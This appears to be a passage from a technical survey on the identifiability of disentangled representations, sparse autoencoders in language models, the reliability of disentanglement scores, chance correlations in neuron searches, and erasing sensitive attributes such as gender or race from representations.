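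Matthes and colleagues also prove identifiability under looser conditions. Two factors can affect some of the same pixels if neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's, given some further technical assumptions. Another sufficient condition is that the true factors have fewer effects in total than any mixture of them. The learned model must satisfy the same kind of condition as the real process, and the factors are recovered up to reordering and an invertible change within each factor.

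The lamp and the pale wall from the previous section still don't meet these conditions. If the lamp lights the whole room, it affects every pixel that the wall's paleness affects, so the lamp's set of pixels contains the wall's. If the lighting is even, the condition based on counting effects fails as well. Brightening the lamp while darkening the wall by the right amount leaves the wall's pixels unchanged, so this mixture affects fewer pixels than the lamp alone.

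Nelson and colleagues instead assume that the generating process is nearly isometric, meaning that equal steps in the factors cause changes of roughly equal size in the observation. Sliding a white square across a black background fits this assumption, because a small step flips the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the true process preserves distances, the process that uses the curved rival *h* from the previous section does not. Near the point (0.9, 0.5), a small step in the first factor moves the rival coordinates 1.5 times as far, while a step in the second moves them only 0.66 times as far.

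The only transformations that preserve all distances are rotations, reflections and shifts. The nonlinear problem therefore reduces to the linear one that Comon solved, and independent component analysis (ICA) can approximately recover independent, non-Gaussian factors up to order and sign. This result requires both near-isometry and an autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

That theorem concerns structural identifiability, or agreement with the true factors. Nelson and colleagues prove statistical identifiability, or agreement between training runs, under weaker assumptions. If a network's outputs are the same in every run, and the map from one of its layers to the outputs distorts small distances by at most a factor of 1 + *L*, then two runs agree on that layer up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²). The result covers middle layers,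 while earlier theory for language models covered only the last layer. Because it assumes almost nothing about the data, it cannot show that the shared representation matches any true factor.

ICA can also choose a common set of axes for two runs, but it only partly succeeded in a real language model. Nelson and colleagues compared the two copies of Pythia-160M directly to find the best rotation, which lowered the average mismatch from 0.219 to 0.150. ICA lowered it only to 0.202, a quarter of the possible improvement. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their inputs, ICA achieved nearly 60% of the possible improvement.

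### What follows for a trained language model

Theorem 1 applies to someone who has only unlabelled observations. A researcher studying a trained language model can also read its activations, change them and run it on labelled prompts. Labels directly distinguish the true factors from the alternatives. If we label which requests concern a social group, a probe trained on Network B soon learns to predict the label from the sum of the network's two neurons. The theorem therefore does not count against a supervised search for a direction that tracks fairness or privacy.

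Such a search can still go wrong for other reasons. If nearly all the privacy prompts name a person, the probe may find a direction that tracks names. Pairs of prompts that keep the name and change only the request would expose this error. Labels also do not show what the network does with a factor. Testing that requires interventions, but their results can fit several explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

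The positive theorems differ in how well they suit language. Restrictions on shared pixels have no obvious counterpart in text. The word "sister", for example, indicates both a person's sex and a family relationship, so changing either factor changes the same word. Near-isometry is hard to check, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. Pairs look more practical, because it is easy to rewrite a request to ask for personal data. The theorem allows the rewrite to change other factors too, as long as they do not change every time.

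The theorem about pairs, however, assumes that activations depend linearly on the factors. Rajendran and colleagues make a similar assumption for language models, reasoning that the training data are diverse enough for the model to have learned the factors up to a linear transformation. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue for this assumption in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They claim that a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the factors up to linear mixing, and that a search for sparse combinations then separates them. The argument requires that training reaches the best possible solution, the activations preserve the factors, and every factor matters for the task. If a model could predict text equally well without a factor, the argument gives no reason to expect that factor in its activations.

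### Sparse autoencoders trained without labels

The impossibility theorem bears more directly on sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on unlabelled activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation *x* as *Dz*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one learned feature, and the code *z* lists how active each feature is, with only a few nonzero entries. This approach assumes linearity and sparsity. If activations are weighted sums of factors, linearity excludes the nonlinear alternatives in Theorem 1. Researchers must still choose among linear decompositions, and Comon's theorem does not solve this problem because there are more features than neurons.

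Even when the dictionary *D* is known, the codes may not be unique. In a plane with three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the activation (3, 1) equals 3 times the first feature plus 1 times the second. It also equals 2 times the first plus √2 times the third. Both codes are exact and have two active features, but they imply different things about what the model represents.

As *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) explains, the overlap between features determines how sparse the codes must be to avoid this. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two features, a classical theorem guarantees that a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features is the unique sparsest code. With 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features. Researchers often allow more, so newer theorems take into account which features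 occur together.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the data nearly determine the feature directions under certain conditions. The main conditions are that each activation combines only a few features, that features are not too faint when present, that their directions are almost at right angles, and that they rarely occur together. The last condition is demanding because, for any two features, the share of one's occurrences that include the other must be far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that threshold is 1%. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold of about 6%.

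Many pairs of ordinary concepts break this condition because one implies the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Barez and colleagues use the same word to illustrate a known failure called absorption, in which a "starts with S" feature fails to activate on "short" because the direction of a more specific feature for that word includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also permits splitting, where several narrower features replace a broad one. One autoencoder could therefore have a single feature for social groups while another has a dozen, and both would count as correct.

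Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for a simplified autoencoder. They prove that it recovers the true features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, and show that it can fail otherwise. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature no longer ranks first. But the last two features point in opposite directions, so the activation preserves only the difference between their values. No method, including a better autoencoder, could recover both values from that activation alone.

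These results concern the true features, which nobody can observe in a language model. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) instead study agreement between training runs. They prove that the ambiguity in the plane can affect whole datasets. For some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on a share of the inputs. They also show that two runs learn nearly the same features and codes, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct the activations well and the features active in any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal. The inputs must also be varied enough that, for instance, no two features always occur together.

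They tested the theory by adding improvements one at a time to a standard autoencoder that keeps the 40 largest values. In the table, overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the features that two runs activate on the same input. Similarity is the average cosine between matched features in the two runs' dictionaries.

| Autoencoder | Overlap, simulated data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Pythia-160M |
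|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Plus a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Plus a five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two standard autoencoders shared only about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical input, although their dictionaries looked fairly similar. With the full set of improvements, agreement was almost perfect on simulated data but slightly lower than the standard version's on the language model. The fully improved version also reconstructed the language model's activations more accurately than any of the others, so low reconstruction error does not show that the features are reproducible. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums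 of fixed directions, whereas the simulated data were constructed that way.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features stay the same when researchers retrain it from a different random start. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary substantially. This complicates safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare in ordinary text. Barez and colleagues advise treating learned features as one valid approximate decomposition among several, and suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable when the concept is known in advance.

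## Simulations with known factors, and how far the scores can be trusted

The factors behind real text or photographs are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether a method has recovered them. Researchers can instead generate data from factors they choose, and score how closely each unit of a learned representation follows one factor. They first used such simulations to compare learning methods. More recently they have tested the scores themselves, and found that some can be high even when a representation is entangled, incomplete or random.

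### The study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues published the best-known comparison in the same paper as Theorem 1. They tested six methods based on the VAE, each of which adds a penalty to the usual training objective to encourage separate units. They trained each method on seven image datasets with known factors, using six regularisation strengths (the weight of the penalty) and 50 random seeds, which determine a network's initial weights and the other random choices in training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten units in the representation.

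They computed six scores for each model. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores measure how well a classifier can tell from the units which factor was held fixed while the others varied. The other four are calculated from a table of how strongly each unit relates to each factor. The mutual information gap (MIG), for example, is the difference between the two highest amounts of information that any units carry about a factor. It is large when a single unit holds most of the information about the factor, so it measures compactness more than modularity.

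The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting could therefore outscore a run with a good one because of the seed alone, so a comparison based on one run per method would mean very little.

For each unit, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the VAE draws a random value from that distribution. Stronger penalties made these random values less correlated across units, as intended. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and the means generally became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, a method whose penalty acts directly on the means.

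*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven scores. Seeds and settings still mattered more than the method. The scores also disagreed systematically, partly because they are based on different definitions of disentanglement and partly because they use different methods to estimate how units relate to factors.

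Some runs separated the factors well, even though the basic VAE objective doesn't favour separate units. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, draw on an analysis by Michal Rolínek and others, who traced this success to peculiarities in how programmers implement VAEs. These peculiarities push the units to change the image in directions at right angles to each other, much like the condition that Simon and colleagues later placed on the factors. Different factors also tend to change different numbers of pixels, which helps the model separate them.

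### Picking out a good run

The seed would matter less if developers could recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues found that quantities computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the best method and strength on one dataset and reusing them. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, this choice matched or beat a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the score changed as well. Random choice would give about 50%, so someone with a new dataset would gain little.

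A few labels largely solve the problem on these simple images. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four of the datasets. They found that they could pick out good runs using MIG or the DCI score computed on 100 labelled images. This still worked when they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones or grouped each factor's values into at most five bins. Labelling only two of the factors also worked, though less well. Using the 100 labels during training gave better results than using them only to choose among finished models.

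Duan and colleagues instead tried to score models without labels. Their method trains several models that differ only in their seeds and checks whether each informative unit in one model has a single close match in another. They reason that disentangled VAE runs will tend to find the same factors, while entangled runs will each mix them differently. Across two datasets, the method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those from four label-based scores, or 0.60 when it also compared models with different settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so the method agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves.

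However, this measures only what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, so the factors the runs share may not be the true ones. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't detect a single good model among many bad ones and that it often prefers models that learn only some of the factors. In 2022, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* proposed another label-free method but still described the problem as open.

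Label-based scores have their own weakness, because someone has to decide which list of factors is correct. Duan and colleagues give the example of colour, which we can describe by hue, saturation and brightness or by amounts of red, green and blue. A model that learns one description perfectly will score lower if the labels use the other.

### Whether disentanglement saves data

Researchers had long expected disentangled representations to help later learning, since a classifier that needs only an object's colour could read one unit and ignore the rest. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation. They divided the accuracy after 100 training examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio close to 1 meant the small sample was almost as good as the large one. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably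 have higher ratios. Locatello and colleagues cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled and other tasks might give a different result.

Disentanglement did help with a harder task, solving puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver chooses which of six images completes a three-by-three grid. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained 3,600 puzzle-solving networks on the outputs of 360 VAE-based models. Networks given more disentangled representations learned faster and from fewer examples. Most of the 360 models reconstructed their images well, so the advantage probably came from how they arranged the information rather than how much they kept.

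The benefit also depends on which score we use. In a repeat of the 100-versus-10,000 test on six datasets, *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) found that only a high MIG reliably went with better efficiency. High BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores went with worse efficiency. A more recent positive result comes from *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026). After only 100 training examples, a small network that read the disentangled representation achieved an AUC of 0.987 on a new classification task. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

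Even perfect separation does not guarantee that a network will handle new combinations of factors. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, gave a network the horizontal and vertical position of a blurred spot in separate units and trained it to draw the spot. The training images covered every horizontal and every vertical position, but none had a spot in the central region. When given a position there, the network drew several spots, apparently by overlaying training images that shared one of the two coordinates. Its later layers had mixed factors that were separate at the input. The same could happen in a language model, so finding separate units in one layer is weak evidence of how later layers use them.

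### What the standard scores measure

These studies all rely on their scores. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues tested several common scores on representations they built by hand, so they knew the right answer in advance. Three of these scores are especially important for what follows.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different unit and averages the absolute correlations, using whichever pairing gives the highest average. For *d* factors *z*ᵢ and as many units *ẑ*ᵢ, it is

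MCC = max over pairings π of (1/*d*) Σᵢ |corr(*z*ᵢ, *ẑ*_π(*i*))|.

Network A has an MCC of 1. Network B, whose neurons hold the sum and the difference of the factors, has an MCC of 0.71 if the factors are uncorrelated and vary equally. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering factors and found that MCC was by far the most common score, used in 25 of them.

*R*² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the units can predict, averaged over the factors. Both networks score 1, because the regression can combine Network B's neurons to undo the mixing. *R*² therefore measures whether information about the factors is present and easy to read, but not whether the factors are in separate units.

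DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. All three start from a model that predicts every factor from the units. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of unit *i*'s total contribution to these predictions that goes towards factor *j*. The unit's disentanglement is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ) / ln *d*,

and the overall score is an average that gives more weight to units that contribute more. A unit that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and a unit that helps predict all of them equally scores 0. Completeness asks the same question in reverse, namely whether each factor depends on one unit, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

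The denominator ln *d* makes the disentanglement score depend on how many factors we label. A unit that serves fairness and privacy equally scores 0 if these are the only two factors. If we also label eight factors unrelated to the unit, its score rises to 1 − ln 2/ln 10, or 0.70, although the unit hasn't changed.

### Representations built to test the scores

Joshi and colleagues first varied the correlation ρ between the factors while leaving the representation alone. A score that measures only the representation should stay the same. Suppose that two units both hold *z*₁ + *z*₂. They are identical, so no method could recover the two factors from them. Their MCC is nevertheless

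√((1 + ρ)/2),

which is 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. If one factor almost duplicates the other, a unit that follows their sum also follows each of them closely. A milder mixture, with units *z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂ and 0.5*z*₁ + *z*₂, goes from 0.89 to 0.99.

Correlation between the factors can also lower the MCC. Network B's second neuron holds the difference between the factors, which becomes less correlated with either one as the factors become more correlated with each other. As ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the network's MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. We therefore can't correct an MCC for correlated factors without knowing how the units mix them, which is what the score was supposed to measure. DCI disentanglement fell almost to zero in these tests for even moderately entangled representations, so it could hardly distinguish a mild mixture from a severe one.

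Joshi and colleagues next tested representations that kept some of ten independent factors perfectly and discarded the rest. The MCC was 1.0 even when only one factor remained, because it is calculated only from the pairs that can be formed. *R*² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.1 for one factor. The researchers also prove that, with unlimited data, DCI disentanglement and completeness both equal 1 no matter how many factors are missing, because a missing factor adds nothing to the contributions that these scores average. But in their simulations with 1,000 examples, DCI disentanglement declined as factors were removed, perhaps because the predictors for missing factors picked up noise.

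This is arguably a problem with how people read DCI, since a representation with one clean unit is modular. Informativeness would reveal the missing factors, but only if researchers report it. Sometimes a missing factor is harmless. In the electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation that encodes current and resistance doesn't need a separate unit for voltage. None of the scores accounted for this, though *R*² and DCI did better when the redundant factor depended on only one other factor.

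Language models have far more units than there are labelled factors, and the third test simulated this with five factors and up to 50 units. In one representation, several units shared each factor but no unit mixed two. For example, two units might hold sin *z* and cos *z*, which together determine an angle *z*. The factors were fully recoverable, yet the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to 0.65 with ten, because it matches each factor with only one unit. DCI disentanglement handled this case well but failed on another. When every unit was a linear mixture of all five factors, the DCI score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten. With so many mixtures available, the predictor may have found a few that each happened to favour one factor.

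Finally, Joshi and colleagues replaced the representation with random numbers unrelated to the factors. *R*² stayed near zero because they measured it on examples that the regression had not seen. The MCC was higher, reaching about 0.83 in one setting with half as many units as examples. DCI disentanglement was also somewhat too high when there were few examples.

These failures cast little doubt on the 12,000-model study, which had ten units per model, factors that varied independently and plenty of labelled images. A search for safety neurons, however, usually has thousands of units, correlated factors and only a few hundred labelled prompts. Joshi and colleagues did not test yes-or-no factors, and nobody yet knows how often trained networks resemble their hand-built examples. But the problem with random numbers follows from simple statistics and applies to any large search.

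### Chance correlations among thousands of neurons

Suppose we record 10,000 neurons on 200 prompts, label each prompt as seeking personal data or not, and look for the neuron that best matches the labels. If none of the neurons has anything to do with privacy, each correlation will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√200, or 0.07. But the search reports only the largest of 10,000 such numbers. With *m* units and *n* examples, Joshi and colleagues approximate the largest absolute correlation as

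√((2 ln *m*)/*n*).

Here ln 10,000 is 9.21, so the result is √(18.42/200), or 0.30. This is slightly too high, since a more careful calculation for independent neurons gives about 0.28. For small samples the approximation can be far too low, as in the setting where random numbers had an MCC of about 0.83 and it gives 0.48.

The table shows how the approximate best chance correlation depends on the size of the search.

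| Units searched | 200 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The chance correlation depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of units. Searching 10,000 times as many units raises it by less than a factor of two, while quadrupling the number of examples halves it. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when there is more than one unit for every ten examples. That rule makes sense for small representations but is too strict for large ones. At that ratio, the formula gives a chance correlation of 0.21 for 10 units and 100 examples, but only 0.01 for 10,000 units and 100,000 examples.

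How much evidence a correlation of 0.30 provides therefore depends on how we chose the neuron. It is strong evidence if we chose the neuron before looking at the data, because a correlation this large would arise by chance only about once in 60,000 tries. For the best of 10,000 neurons, a correlation of 0.30 is unremarkable and provides almost no evidence. Selecting more neurons doesn't avoid this problem. If we selected the top 50 in this example, we could expect all of them to have correlations of about 0.2 or more even if the network had no privacy neurons.

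Real neurons and prompts are not independent, which can make the chance correlation either lower or higher than the calculated 0.30. Many neurons in a network respond alike, so a search through 10,000 of them has fewer than 10,000 independent chances to find a high correlation, and this lowers the figure. But researchers often write prompts from templates, and 200 prompts from 20 templates may carry little more information than 20 separate prompts. The chance correlation could then be much higher than 0.30.

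Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score on a random representation with the same numbers of units, factors and examples, and reporting the result as a baseline. For a language model, we can get a more realistic baseline by keeping the recorded activations and shuffling the labels, which preserves the similarities between neurons. If the prompts come from templates that each have a single label, we should shuffle the labels between templates instead of between prompts. We then repeat the whole search many times with different shuffles and report how often the best shuffled result equals or exceeds the real one. We should also test the chosen neuron on new prompts. The typical chance correlation for one neuron on 200 new prompts is only 0.07, so finding a correlation of 0.30 again would be convincing evidence of a real association, though the neuron might be responding to names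 rather than privacy.

Random baselines are also useful when a score is far above zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder is frozen at random values. When probes could use the five best features for each concept, the partly random versions scored only 3–8% lower. A probe can therefore score high because the model's activations contain a concept, even if the autoencoder hasn't learned a separate feature for it.

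## Tests for whether a sensitive attribute leaks outside its assigned units

Even when one neuron tracks an attribute, other neurons may encode it too. For example, a bank could try to keep a sensitive attribute such as an applicant's sex out of its loan decisions by deleting the units that encode it, but this fails if the remaining units also encode it. Researchers use a leakage test to check for this. The test covers what a representation stores about a person, not how a language model answers requests.

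### How the test works

The researcher assigns the attribute to certain units, removes them, and trains a probe to predict the attribute from the remaining units. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the attribute has leaked. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, call this a disentanglement audit and pair it with a predictiveness audit, in which a probe sees only the assigned units. The second audit is needed because a representation that had lost the attribute entirely would also pass the first.

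A probe's accuracy means little unless we compare it with the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, of which only 1,423 show a chest tube, so a probe that always answers "no tube" is right 92.6% of the time. Many researchers report the AUC instead, because it is 0.5 for random guessing no matter how rare the attribute is.

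A probe can also succeed by memorising. If photographs of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn to recognise people and recall the sex of each. To detect this with a control task, we give each person one random label for all their photographs and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does as well on the random labels as on sex, its success is not evidence that the units encode sex. He et al. prevent the problem by keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. They also shuffle the labels to measure how high the AUC can get by chance, and on the X-rays they count only values above 0.578 as leakage.

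When factors are correlated, comparing a probe's accuracy with chance is not enough. If most of the tall people in a dataset are men, a unit that encodes only height will predict sex better than chance. Creager and colleagues therefore measure how well a classifier can predict the attribute from the true values of the other factors, without using the image. If a probe does no better than this classifier, its accuracy may reflect only the correlation in the data.

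### Why the remaining units need testing together

Testing the remaining units one at a time can miss a leak completely. Suppose two of these units are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the attribute is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The two units together then determine the attribute, even though each alone carries no information about it.

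| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe for leakage needs access to all the units outside the attribute's assigned set at once, because several units can together reveal an attribute that none of them reveals alone. Suppose two of these units are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the attribute is 1 only when they differ. A probe on either unit alone has 50% accuracy, but a probe on both can be right every time. Testing every pair is not enough either, because an attribute can depend in the same way on three units, or thirty, while any smaller selection of them reveals nothing.

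The probe also has to be flexible enough to learn how the units encode the attribute. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives every example a probability of one half when trained on the two units in the table. A hand-picked threshold on their sum would get three of the four rows right, but ordinary training does not find it. A small neural network can learn the rule easily. When a probe fails, the attribute may therefore still be present in a form that this class of probe did not learn from this much data.

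### Whether disentangled representations give fairer predictions

Entanglement can make predictions unfair even when the sensitive attribute is independent of the target. Suppose each is present in half of all people, and the representation contains only their sum. A sum of 0 or 2 determines the target, but with a sum of 1 the target is equally likely to be present or absent. A classifier that answers "yes" with the target's true probability given each sum will say yes to 75% of the people who have the attribute and 25% of those who don't.

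Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, prove that even a perfect classifier can be unfair in this way, though in some such cases no representation would allow predictions that are both accurate and fair. They then tested for this unfairness in the 12,600 image models from the study described in the previous section. For each pair of factors, they treated one as the target and the other as sensitive, and they trained more than 90,000 classifiers in total, all without the sensitive factor's labels. They measured unfairness as the distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution when the sensitive factor was held at one value, averaged over its values. This measure would be 25% in the example above, and it reached 15–25% for the worst representations on five of the seven datasets.

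Higher values on five of the six disentanglement scores correlated with lower unfairness on every dataset, and DCI disentanglement had the strongest correlation. More disentangled representations also gave more accurate classifiers, which might have explained the lower unfairness. When Locatello and colleagues compared representations of similar accuracy, the correlation weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on two datasets. Accuracy was also a useful guide to fairness, since the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2% of trials.

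The exception was the modularity score, which is awkward because that score is meant to measure disentanglement in the usual sense. The study also covers only simple images whose factors are known and vary independently. Locatello and colleagues warn that a different collection of models might show a different relationship.

### Reserving units for the attribute

Creager and colleagues used labels to handle correlated factors. Their model is a VAE that reserves one unit for each sensitive attribute. Training rewards each reserved unit for predicting its own attribute and penalises statistical dependence between the reserved units and everything else. A user who wants predictions that don't depend on sex or age can delete those two units without needing labels.

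They tested it on images of simple shapes, sampled so that shape was correlated with horizontal position. The task was to predict position without favouring either group of shapes. Deleting the shape unit removed almost all the difference in prediction rates between the groups and reduced accuracy very little. In VAEs trained without attribute labels, deleting the unit most correlated with shape reduced the difference by no more than about 0.05. In the leakage test, a stronger reward for predicting the attribute from its own unit also made shape harder to recover from the other units.

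The method did less well on real data. On statistics for 1,994 neighbourhoods, where the three sensitive attributes were correlated, it usually beat the alternatives, but not for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, which contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, neither the method nor the standard one it was compared with was consistently better, and for some subgroups none of the settings tried made its predictions fair.

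### Attributes that survive adversarial training

Another approach trains an encoder on its main task while a second network, called an adversary, learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output. Training also adjusts the encoder to make those predictions fail. Even if the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, the encoder's output may still contain information about the attribute.

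Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested that conclusion on Twitter messages. Their main tasks were to predict whether a message was positive and whether it mentioned another user. They balanced every attribute, so chance accuracy was 50%. For race, they used labels inferred from dialect and location. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output.

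| Main task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary used | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, but a new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on messages that neither network had seen. This is probably because the encoder was trained only against the adversary's current state at each step, whereas the new classifier could train for as long as needed on the output of a fixed encoder. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because attributes could also be recovered from the data used in the adversarial training.

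Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped only in some cases. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy of predicting race in the sentiment experiment to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that nobody should trust the adversary's own score. The gender and age figures also call for some caution because those labels came from only 436 users, and a classifier may partly recognise authors unless each author's messages are all in either the training set or the test set.

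### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaced adversarial training with a formula. Its central result is that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average representation, so if those representations are the same, its average output is the same for every class. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing the predictor's outputs with their average never increases the expected loss, and a constant guess does at least as well.

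Least-squares concept erasure makes the class averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the class averages, and undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes one dimension. Applied to BERT representations of short biographies, it reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the erased data.

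The guarantee does not cover nonlinear information, as the exclusive-or example shows. Both classes have the average (½, ½), so the representation already meets the condition and *LEACE* would not change it, although the two units together reveal the attribute perfectly. Real representations also contain plenty of nonlinear information. He and colleagues erased attributes from the outputs of four image models, using 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as guaranteed. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.538–0.554 and small neural networks reached 0.863–0.903.

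### Erasure when the attribute and the task are related

He and colleagues also prove that linear erasure makes a representation less useful for a task whenever the erased attribute is associated with that task. Their main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but wants to hide who has had a chest tube. In these data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

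Suppose the representation were perfectly disentangled, with a unit *t* that is 1 if there is a tube and a unit *p* that is 1 if there is a pneumothorax. Deleting *t* would leave *p*, which is higher on average for images with a tube. A linear probe could use that difference to predict the tube, so LEACE has to remove it too. It makes *t* constant and replaces *p* with *p* − 0.77*t*, apart from a constant shift. The new unit is 0 for images with neither condition, −0.77 for a tube alone, 1 for pneumothorax alone and 0.23 for both. Its average is now 0.11 with or without a tube, as the guarantee requires. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the new unit whether there was a tube, which they couldn't have done from *p*.

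The real X-rays showed a milder version of the same problem. After LEACE, an attack on the representation could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, well above the chance threshold of 0.578. A hospital would miss this leak if it only compared the best attack on the representation, which reached 0.804, with prediction from the diagnosis alone, which reaches 0.886. LEACE also lowered a linear probe's AUC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731.

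An alternative from He and colleagues equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis, which in the two-unit example removes *t* and leaves *p* unchanged. It restored the AUC for pneumothorax to 0.865 with about the same leakage within diagnoses (0.767). This suits a hospital that has already decided to reveal the diagnosis, but not someone who wants equal outcomes across groups, because the link between diagnosis and tube remains in the data.

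### Erasure against nonlinear probes

To defeat every probe, a representation must be statistically independent of the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for this by minimising a measure of dependence. Roughly, the measure is higher when people with similar representations also tend to share the attribute. With unlimited data and a suitable definition of similarity, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Their method, Obliviator, reduces the measure over many small steps, each designed to preserve other information.

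The most successful of several kinds of nonlinear probe still recovered the sensitive attribute from fine-tuned BERT representations after the best earlier methods were applied, with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on three datasets. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to about chance. It also lowered accuracy on the main task, especially when it was run without task labels to identify what to preserve. This loss was smaller for representations from newer language models and larger when the data were skewed, for example when one dialect supplied 80% of the happy messages and 20% of the sad ones.

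Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report an even better trade-off on the biographies, without using profession labels. They train an autoencoder whose decoder receives the attribute separately, and penalise dependence between the code and the attribute. If the code is independent of the attribute, and the decoder can perfectly rebuild the original when given both, erasure has removed only the attribute.

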